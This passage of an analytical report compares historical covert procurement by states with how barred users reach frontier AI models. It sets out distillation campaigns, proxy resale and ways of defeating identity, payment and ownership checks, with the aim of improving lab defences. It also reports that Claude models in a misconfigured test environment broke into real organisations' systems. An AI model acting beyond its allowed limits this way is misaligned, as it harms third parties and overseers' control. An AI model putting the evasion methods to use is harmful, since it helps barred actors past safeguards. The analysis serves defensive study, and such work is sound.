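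Contractors buying for a domestic intelligence service can also use a false name. In 2019 the FBI, which handles domestic intelligence as well as crime, used Riva Networks, a small New Jersey contractor, to buy access to Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli company NSO. In November 2021 Riva signed another contract with NSO under the name Cleopatra Holdings, and its chief executive also used a false name, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Deccan Herald as *A front company and a fake identity*. This contract was for Landmark, a tool that let officials secretly track people in Mexico through their phones. Days earlier, the Biden administration had put NSO on a blacklist that effectively stopped American companies from doing business with it.

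NSO knew roughly who its customer was. The contract named the "United States government" as the ultimate user, but it was unclear which agency had authorised the deal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US government may already be violating its own executive order*. The newspaper exposed the contract in April 2023, about 17 months after it was signed. When its reporters went to Cleopatra's listed address, the person who answered the door had never heard of the company, according to Gizmodo.

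White House officials said they had not known about the contract, and they told the FBI to find out who was using the tool. *Who Paid for a Mysterious Spy Tool?* (Mazzetti, Bergman and Goldman, 2023) reported that the FBI found that it was the user itself. The bureau said it had used the tool unwittingly, according to NCJA's *FBI Says It Used Controversial Spying Tool Unwittingly*. If that is true, an agency can deny in good faith that it has a restricted product when it does have one.

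Peter Williams could obtain restricted technology without a front company because he worked for the manufacturer. He ran Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. Over about three years, he sold at least eight components of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Trenchant learned in late 2024 that one of its products had reached an unauthorised broker, but it put Williams in charge of investigating the leak. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets in October 2025, and a US court sent him to prison in 2026. The plea establishes that the tools reached a Russian reseller, but not that a Russian intelligence service used them.

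American agencies have also bought from their adversaries. In a well-known story, the CIA used intermediaries to buy Soviet titanium for the spy planes Lockheed built in the 1960s. The story comes mainly from people who worked on the planes or flew them. Their recollections are weak evidence of who the intermediaries were, how much metal they bought and whether the Soviet sellers suspected anything, so the purchase is not in the table below.

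### Who found out first

| Case | What the state wanted | Channel | Time before discovery | Who found out first | What the seller knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet VPK programme | Weapons technology and electronics | Intelligence services, trade bodies, dummy companies | About 11 years for the programme as a whole | French intelligence, from a KGB defector in place | Varied from nothing to everything |
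| Toshiba–Kongsberg | Machines for quieter submarine propellers | Trading companies | About 4 years | Disputed: Cocom, from a partner's employee, or US officials | Knew, and falsified the paperwork |
| Matrix Churchill | Machine tools for munitions | Hidden ownership of the toolmaker | Weeks for British intelligence; over 2 years for Customs | British intelligence, from company insiders | Managers knew |
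| Serniya | Electronics and test equipment | Moscow companies and New York shell companies | Up to about 5 years | US authorities made it public | Allegedly deceived |
| FBI and NSO | Phone tracking | Contractor under a cover name | About 17 months | The press | Knew the user was American, perhaps not which agency |
| Trenchant | Exploits | Company insider and a Russian broker | About 2 years to the first sign of a leak | The company, though it missed the culprit | The company didn't know; its manager did the selling |

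No seller in the table is known to have identified the concealed buyer by checking its customers. Toshiba Machine and Matrix Churchill did not want to, and Serniya's suppliers dealt with shell companies set up to pass such checks. Trenchant noticed a loss only after its product had turned up elsewhere.

People with inside knowledge were much better at exposing these acquisitions. Vetrov, Kumagai and the two informants at Matrix Churchill had all taken part in the business they revealed, and their motives for revealing it ranged from ideology to blackmail. This suggests that a tip from a disgruntled reseller or former contractor is one of an investigator's more promising leads, even if the person has something to gain.

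Foreign services also helped. The French passed on Vetrov's documents, the West Germans alerted British Customs, and the Americans confronted Japan. The Landmark contract was the only case the press exposed first, but the press played a larger part in making governments act. Japan had denied the Toshiba sale for about a year before newspapers reported it.

Those who discovered these acquisitions often kept quiet. British intelligence knew about Matrix Churchill more than two years before Customs began its enquiries, and the CIA used Vetrov's documents to sabotage Line X's purchases. The date a case became public is therefore unreliable evidence of when it was first discovered.

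These cases are a biased sample because all of them were exposed. Purchases leave records when a partner talks or the case goes to trial, but a competent buyer with discreet suppliers may leave none. The durations in the table are probably too short, because purchases that are still secret have no end date and are left out.

The Soviet figures are unusually valuable because they come from the side acquiring the technology. The VPK recorded about 3,500 requirements as fully met in five years, at a time when Weiss and his colleagues could point to only a few suspicious incidents. The total includes lawful purchases and open documents, so it is not a count of crimes the West missed. Soviet managers also tended to exaggerate what the programme had saved them. But the gap is so wide that a lack of known cases is very weak evidence about how much a service has obtained.

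### How far the comparison with AI holds

Customs officers can inspect machinery as it leaves a country, and inspectors can find it years later. The propeller-milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold each weighed over 220 tonnes and had to leave Japan through a port. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that international inspectors had located 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq by the end of 1992. A request to an AI model does not go through customs, and the user has no machine for inspectors to find.

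However, a lab can monitor how customers use its model through its API and cut them off, whereas Toshiba Machine could do neither once its milling machines were running in Leningrad. A lab that examines its API logs should therefore find a concealed buyer sooner than the sellers in the table did, provided that the buyer behaves differently from ordinary customers. Anthropic, for example, detected the Chinese state-sponsored group of 2025 itself.

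However, covert access to an AI model may be harder to expose because it can involve fewer people. The Toshiba deal needed two manufacturers, two trading firms and repeated visits by engineers from both sides, and anyone involved could have talked. An intelligence officer with a plausible company name and a payment card could open an API account alone, so there would be no one like Kumagai to write a letter. Reseller networks need more staff and paying customers, so someone involved may still expose them.

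An account may stay open even after someone identifies its user as hostile, so an investigator can't infer from an open account that nobody has noticed. British intelligence tolerated Iraq's purchases partly because it was learning from them, and it could learn much more from a log of a rival service's questions to an AI model than from a sales executive's reports.

Distillation has a rough precedent in Soviet copying of Western chips. Soviet engineers based one microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and gave it a similar part number, according to a white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The office expected copying to become harder, because a copier would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing process. Someone distilling a model avoids that problem by copying its answers rather than its inner workings, so the growing complexity of AI models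 protects labs less than the complexity of chips protected Intel.

Stolen weights differ from both goods and API access. The thief takes a copy, so nothing goes missing, and does not have to return to the supplier afterwards. Toshiba Machine's Soviet customer did have to return, because it needed parts and software after the machines arrived, and Japanese prosecutors could charge the company only because of that later need.

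Secret documents are a closer match to a stolen model, but the thief still has to build the technology they describe. The Soviets estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years in developing their own. A model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. Trenchant's exploits were also ready to use, but an exploit usually stops working on software once its maker fixes the flaw, while a stolen model can't be disabled this way.

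## Checking for front companies and resellers

Anthropic says four Chinese AI companies, or people tied to them, had about 45 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell to these companies, so their campaigns are the best evidence of how a barred user gets past a lab's checks.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about a bigger campaign. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

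| Company | Exchanges | Skills the campaign targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Long tasks with software tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and coordinating tools over long tasks |
| Operators tied to Alibaba's Qwen lab | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and working through long tasks unaided |

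The last campaign ran for 45 days, so its accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy programmer might easily match. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a lab that judged each account separately could have missed most of the campaign. Anthropic found the February campaigns largely by comparing traffic across accounts.

The companies' access was also reliable. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered it, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

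In its February post, Anthropic explains that it was confident about the names because request metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post includes no account records that an outsider could check. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had hidden their requests behind third-party routers. DeepSeek is the only one of the four that two labs have publicly accused in detail, though US agencies named six Chinese distillers in September.

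Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's distillation accusation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In the same week, Alibaba sued the Pentagon to get off the list of Chinese military companies, calling the label baseless and saying it had no military affiliation. The lawsuit does not dispute the distillation accusation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have publicly answered Anthropic's February accusation.

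### The market for resold access

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, thinks most of the demand for proxy services comes from people who simply want a better model than they can get legally, such as professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Companies also send internal work through proxies, and some resellers buy in bulk to supply individual customers. Qian thinks Anthropic misreads the market by presenting proxy services mainly as a tool for distillers.

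The customer sets their software to connect to the proxy's server and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Other businesses supply the proxy with accounts, foreign phone numbers and ways to pay. Most of them provide only one or two of these and never meet the others in the chain.

Even if Anthropic closes every account it links to an operator, the account suppliers and customers remain, and Qian estimates that a new proxy can be running within hours. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

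Proxies typically charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because they divide flat-rate subscriptions among many users. Some of their accounts may also be paid for with stolen cards. Qian reports that researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 proxies and found widespread substitution of cheaper models. Models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84 per cent for Google's own service. An investigator therefore can't assume that a suspect who paid a proxy for Claude actually received it.

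Some Chinese developers told Qian that proxies make their real profit by selling logs of customers' requests and the model's answers, which other companies can use for training. She found datasets of Claude's outputs online with no clear origin, but could not verify that operators systematically sell logs. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on Qian's research but treats the sales as established. If proxies do sell logs, a company can distill Claude without opening an account, and the lab would have no reason to suspect that company.

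Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 per cent of the 100 proxy services it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar). Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspected of Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American labs released new models, though the company could not confirm why. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it gains if readers think these payments matter. It describes the trade as a way around US export controls, but the usual obstacle for a Chinese customer is the lab's own terms.

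The Chinese government has tolerated much of this trade. Offering an unregistered AI service is illegal in China, but Qian found that most proxies do so unpunished, and that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. In August 2026, however, Chinese police acted against these services, also known as relay platforms.

Large companies can also get access through their own offices abroad. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) cites Financial Times sources who said in July 2026 that Ant, the Chinese payments group affiliated with Alibaba, had used "workarounds" to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) adds that Ant and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly used overseas entities, cloud services and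 VPNs. One of the cloud services was Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (Free Press Journal), which also reported that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

If these reports are right, the companies were probably easier to identify than a proxy's customers, because an overseas unit has a registered owner that a lab or cloud provider can look up.

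### The link to Chinese intelligence

None of the evidence above shows that an intelligence service asked DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Ant or ByteDance to collect Claude's answers, or received the results. The companies also had an obvious commercial reason to collect them, because a better model brings in customers. Even DeepSeek's requests about dissidents and party leaders fit this explanation. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was teaching its own models to steer away from censored topics, which a Chinese chatbot company has to do to stay in business.

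Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives such duties as a reason to exclude Chinese-owned firms wherever they operate. The law doesn't show that any particular company has been asked to cooperate, but because it requires secrecy, a company's denial would be weak evidence that it hasn't. The law presumably applies to proxy operators in China as well, so a Chinese intelligence service might be able to see what people ask Claude by obtaining a proxy's logs.

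Procurement records link the companies' models more directly to the state. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, documented dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed nearly 3,000 of the military's AI-related contracts and found that Chinese policy creates regular routes for commercial AI to reach military and intelligence users.

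However, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military contractor can build on them without the company's help. The contracts are therefore better evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's models than that DeepSeek agreed to supply them. US officials went further, saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. This is the most direct public statement about any of these companies, but outsiders can't examine the official sources it relies on. It also does not mention Claude.

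A Chinese intelligence service benefited from the distillation only if a company's model learned something useful from Claude, the service uses that model, and it uses what the model learned from Claude. This is plausible, and may be likely for the military given how many systems it buys, but nobody has publicly shown all three in a single case. DeepSeek, the company with the best-documented state ties, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February campaigns.

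The evidence that state bodies have used Claude for propaganda is more direct. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers to state media outlets and government propaganda offices that used it to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A propaganda office isn't usually an intelligence service, but running fake accounts is a covert operation, and the work of the two can overlap. These users evidently got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time.

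### Checking identity, purpose and payment

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country can prompt the request, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). This stops people who live in a barred country and have only their own documents. In October, users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

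The check is less consistent with Chinese passports. One user reported passing a review on 31 October and losing the account after another review on 12 November, while other users kept their access. Anthropic had not published totals for checks or closures by then, so outsiders could not work out how often it got these decisions wrong.

Checking customers is difficult partly because a passport doesn't show whether someone is allowed to use Claude. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules depend on where people are, where their employer is registered and who controls that employer. A Russian who lives in Paris and works for a French company breaks none of these rules. A crude check based on nationality would therefore block some emigrants from a tool they may use lawfully.

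Qian reports that agents in the reseller market recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity verification in person, so the face and the document are both real but the user is someone else. An intelligence service could do the same, and it can probably get genuine passports in false names. A lab may discover that verification failed when the same face appears under several names, or when one person's verified account is active around the clock.

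Asking customers what they want the model for takes little staff time, but on its own it catches only those who honestly describe a forbidden use. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, in which an applicant's stated purpose matters, and it has since tightened verification for those programmes. A false answer can still be useful later, because an investigator can compare it with what the customer did. If a company that said it would translate manuals uses the model to test a foreign ministry's network, the question failed to keep it out, but the lab has grounds to close the account at once. This depends on someone making the comparison. British intelligence had the evidence to check Matrix Churchill's export applications, but nobody compared the two in time.

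Software can match a card to a billing address, so the check costs little. It excludes some honest customers who have no suitable card, and it catches careless operators, such as those who pay for many accounts with one card. It does not identify a proxy's customers, because they pay the proxy, not the lab. Their payments may appear in WeChat's or Alipay's records, which an American lab can't see, or on a public blockchain, where a firm like Chainalysis can sometimes trace them. When a proxy has used stolen cards, the lab may first learn of it when the cards' owners dispute the charges.

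### Counting ownership

Chinese companies have set up a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get around restrictions, according to Financial Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Anthropic's September 2025 rule, aimed at such subsidiaries, bars organisations whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from places such as China. Direct or indirect ownership of more than 50% counts as control, but the announcement gives no method for calculating indirect ownership.

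Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 55% of the customer, a software firm in the same city. The Beijing company's economic share of the customer is

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, or 33%.

Anthropic's rule bars this customer because the Beijing company controls it. The Beijing company can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the customer. This lets the Beijing company decide who runs the customer, although it would get only a third of the profits. The rule's test is control, and majority ownership is one example of it. A compliance officer who multiplied the stakes and looked only at the 50% threshold would approve the customer by mistake.

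The US Treasury avoids the problem in its sanctions by counting one link at a time. If a sanctioned company owns at least half of a second company, the Treasury treats the second company as sanctioned and counts its stakes in other companies in full. In the example, this method would give the customer a 55% Chinese owner, which leads to the same answer as the control test. The Treasury's rule and Anthropic's can give different answers for a joint venture split exactly in half, because 50% meets the Treasury's threshold but not Anthropic's "more than 50%". Anthropic would then have to determine who controls the venture.

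Now suppose a Singapore lawyer holds the 60% stake in their own name but has privately agreed to vote as the Beijing company instructs. The lawyer is a nominee, and the Beijing company remains the beneficial owner, the party that actually owns or controls the shares. Its recorded stake in the holding company is now zero, so its recorded share of the customer is 0 × 0.55 = 0, even though control of the customer has not changed. No method of calculating ownership can catch this, because the recorded stake is false.

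The lab has to look beyond the share register to find a nominee. It can ask who paid for the shares, who lends the company money, where the directors worked before and who approves its spending. At Matrix Churchill, the chairman was the link to Iraq.

These inquiries take staff time, and applying the rule loses sales. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The answers also go out of date. The risk-intelligence company Kharon found that Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of the US government listing them. A lab that checks ownership only at sign-up will miss a later change of owner, though it may notice if the customer's requests start to contain the parent company's code or internal project names.

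The wording that took effect in November 2026 covers entities majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The earlier example mentioned only companies as owners. Some Russian outlets reported a new ban, but Anthropic called the change a clarification, and Meduza found that the list of supported countries had not changed since May. A Russian- or Chinese-controlled customer was therefore not necessarily acceptable before November.

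An ownership check should work well against a careless subsidiary of Alibaba, because Alibaba has to publish accounts. It works much less well against a front company run by an intelligence service, because the service does not need to own any shares. An officer can pay a local businessperson who has a real company to open an account.

### Reseller contracts and site visits

A lab can make its resellers responsible for customers it doesn't deal with directly. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* restrict a business customer's own users to Anthropic's list of supported regions. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began requiring approval for outside platforms that connect users directly to its models. According to EconoTimes, these partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

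Such contracts deal with honest resellers that have been lax about their customers. They give the lab a right to ask who sent a suspicious request and a reason to cut off a reseller that can't answer. They do nothing about a proxy that poses as an ordinary customer and never signs as a reseller. One warning sign of such a proxy is a customer with five employees that uses the model as much as a firm of five hundred. The contracts also require the lab to review reseller platforms, and small legitimate platforms may struggle to meet the requirements.

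A lab could visit customers of its most restricted models. This would be too expensive for tens of thousands of accounts but practical for a release as small as Mythos Preview's. A visitor can check whether the company exists, whether its staff understand the work they described, and who has the login. A visit would have raised doubts about Cleopatra Holdings, the false name on NSO's Landmark contract.

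A better-prepared front company would pass a site visit. A visit to the offices of Riva Networks, the real contractor behind the Cleopatra name, might have reassured NSO. A visitor also can't tell whether the customer will later forward requests for someone else. If the AI company detects this at all, it will be from how the customer uses the model.

### Whether stricter checks would work

Anthropic wants better checks by labs, and in its letter of June 2026 it also asked the government to clarify antitrust rules so that labs could share more about distillation attempts, to keep its controls on advanced chips, and to penalise companies that distill American models without permission. It pointed out that Alibaba has a New York stock listing, American investors and operations in the United States, so penalties could hurt it.

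Just Security published a fuller version of the argument. A distiller gains a great deal and risks almost nothing, because the most a lab can do is close the distiller's accounts, and the distiller replaces them within hours. The article proposes that the government first restrict exports to the distilling companies, then sanction the executives and proxy operators involved, and block the companies' assets if they persist. Unlike account closures, these measures would also give the proxies' suppliers a reason to be careful.

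Uren expected the market to adapt to anything short of a complete ban. Each new barrier, from location blocking to live identity checks, has created a business that sells a way around it, and there is too much money in the trade for it to stop. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably have worked against distillers, but only because it led Anthropic to cut off everybody. Uren thought penalties on particular companies were more promising, but doubted that Washington would risk trade relations with Beijing to impose them, since it had just held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

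Uren may have underestimated Washington. By November 2026, Chinese AI developers faced a "dire future" because the US government and American labs were clamping down together, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. But the government's part included the new rule on rented chips, which does little to stop a student in Shanghai from paying a proxy for Claude. Uren's account of the proxy market still seems right, and Qian's research supports it.

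Anyone can look up what proxies charge for resold access, which gives a rough test of whether stricter checks are making accounts scarce. If they were, proxies should have to charge more than a tenth of the official price. But a proxy that is short of accounts may instead keep its price and quietly substitute a worse model.

Neither side's argument is mainly about intelligence services. Unlike a distiller, a service may need only a few accounts, can afford to pay more than the official price for them, and has no stock listing to lose. Penalties that deterred Alibaba would therefore not deter a service directly, though they could reduce the number of other barred users among whom it hides. A lab's checks are likely to help most against a service on limited releases, where the lab can examine every customer and people who know the field can test a false identity with questions.

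## Checking vendors, staff and the security of model weights

Anthropic chose every customer for Mythos Preview, but a group of outsiders gained access on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used the model regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the access. An intelligence service that can't pass as a customer could similarly get access through someone the lab already trusts.

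### The Mythos Preview incident

The group met in a private Discord channel for people seeking information about unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members said they were curious, and they reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's anonymous source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody appears to have confirmed this.

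Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. It did not name the vendor, and it does not appear to have published any findings since.

The statement suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg, though it may have had suspicions it didn't disclose. A spy would not have given a journalist a demonstration, and so could probably have kept access for longer than two weeks.

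Nobody has publicly linked the group to a state. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this guess.

Lindner's other argument, that so many people had access that a leak was nearly inevitable, is stronger. The Next Web counted 12 named launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 further organisations. Suppose 50 organisations each let 50 people use the model, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of lending or losing their access. The chance that at least one of the 2,500 does so is

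1 − 0.999^2,500 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

If the staff are ten times more careful, this risk falls to 22%. But IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* put the number of firms in the programme at about 200 by June, and with four times as many equally careful people, the risk rises to 63%. The inputs to this calculation are invented, but they show how quickly adding partners can cancel out the benefit of better discipline.

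Counting partners also leaves out the lab's outside vendors. Anthropic uses a small number of them to help develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, and the April access came through one of them.

### Weaknesses at other suppliers

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. The agents were working under a programme in which Anthropic allows outsiders to test its defences, and they got in through other companies' business software (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic said they did not reach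 source code, model weights or customers' conversations.

An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the test meant for national security. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust its models. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the problem was significant and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

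In this case, salaries and internal messages may be a greater concern than the weights. An intelligence service could use them to learn who works on a restricted model and who is unhappy there, and then decide whom to approach. However, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

Anthropic was much slower to notice a fault at a company that built hacking tests for it. In the tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the earliest of the four incidents to January 2026. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter published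 by Rep. Casar's office, House members doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic called them partly a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

No one obtained a model through this error. But a lab that goes six months without knowing that a supplier's test machines are on the open internet may not know who can reach them either.

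### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. They could have helped someone build a machine for training models, but they did not include model weights.

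While still working for Google that year, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own company in China. He also applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only the espionage counts required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

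In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions and let the others stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

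On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its investment vehicles (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a major theft of American trade secrets, so the sanctions do not restore the finding that the judge rejected.

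News reports from January to August 2026 that describe Ding as a convicted spy are therefore out of date. The case is good evidence that one engineer could remove a large amount of material, but not that Chinese intelligence asked him to. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, prosecutors usually prove a link to a state through communications, payments or a documented relationship. Investigators in similar cases should look for such evidence before naming a government.

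The article also credits Google with detecting the theft, but the copying went on for about a year, and Ding still worked at Google eight months after it ended.

Other public insider cases in AI have involved commercial rivals. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI. There appears to be no public case of an intelligence service recruiting an employee of a frontier lab. The authorities might know of one and have kept quiet, as British intelligence did about Matrix Churchill.

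### How states recruit and pressure staff

Recruitment often begins with what looks like a career opportunity. In 2023 the British security service MI5 said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites, often while posing as recruiters or consultants. Government talent plans are a more open form of recruitment. Prosecutors at Ding's trial presented evidence that China created them to attract people who could contribute to its economy and technology. Applying to one is usually legal and doesn't make someone a spy, but a lab needs to know if an employee has promised to bring their skills to another government.

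The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, shows how an approach develops. In 2017 Xu arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation, a US aircraft engine maker, to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu then asked for technical details, and later for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. By then the company was working with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

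An employee who would refuse a bribe may still give in to threats. Western security agencies have warned that China pressures people abroad through relatives who still live in China. An employee under such pressure is a victim as well as a risk, and is more likely to report it to the lab's security staff if they expect help rather than dismissal.

### Theft of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. Each is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

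| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals seeking easy targets | One hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
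| 5 | The same services' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought no lab could reach level 5 without government help. The scale's terms are still useful, but RAND assumed human hackers when it estimated the cost of attacks. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours, so a budget that once bought a level 2 attack may now buy a much more serious one. Cathedral reached only business systems, so its success does not show which level protects Anthropic's weights.

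The labs have aimed lower than level 5. When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, its policy said the standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND levels for different dangerous capabilities, none above level 4. Both companies were setting targets, not reporting that an outside inspector had confirmed they met them. No lab appears to have publicly claimed that it could withstand a leading state's top-priority operation.

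Insiders may be a problem even at level 3. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, points out that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. It also notes that Fable 5, the public model, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs in the filters around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too, even if they were not on Anthropic's list of approved customers.

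No state is yet publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights. The two best-known leaks came through people who had permission to hold the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024 the French lab Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers published the files, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

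### Checks, in order

Each of these checks depends on the ones before it. A lab can't give people separate logins, for example, until it knows who they are.

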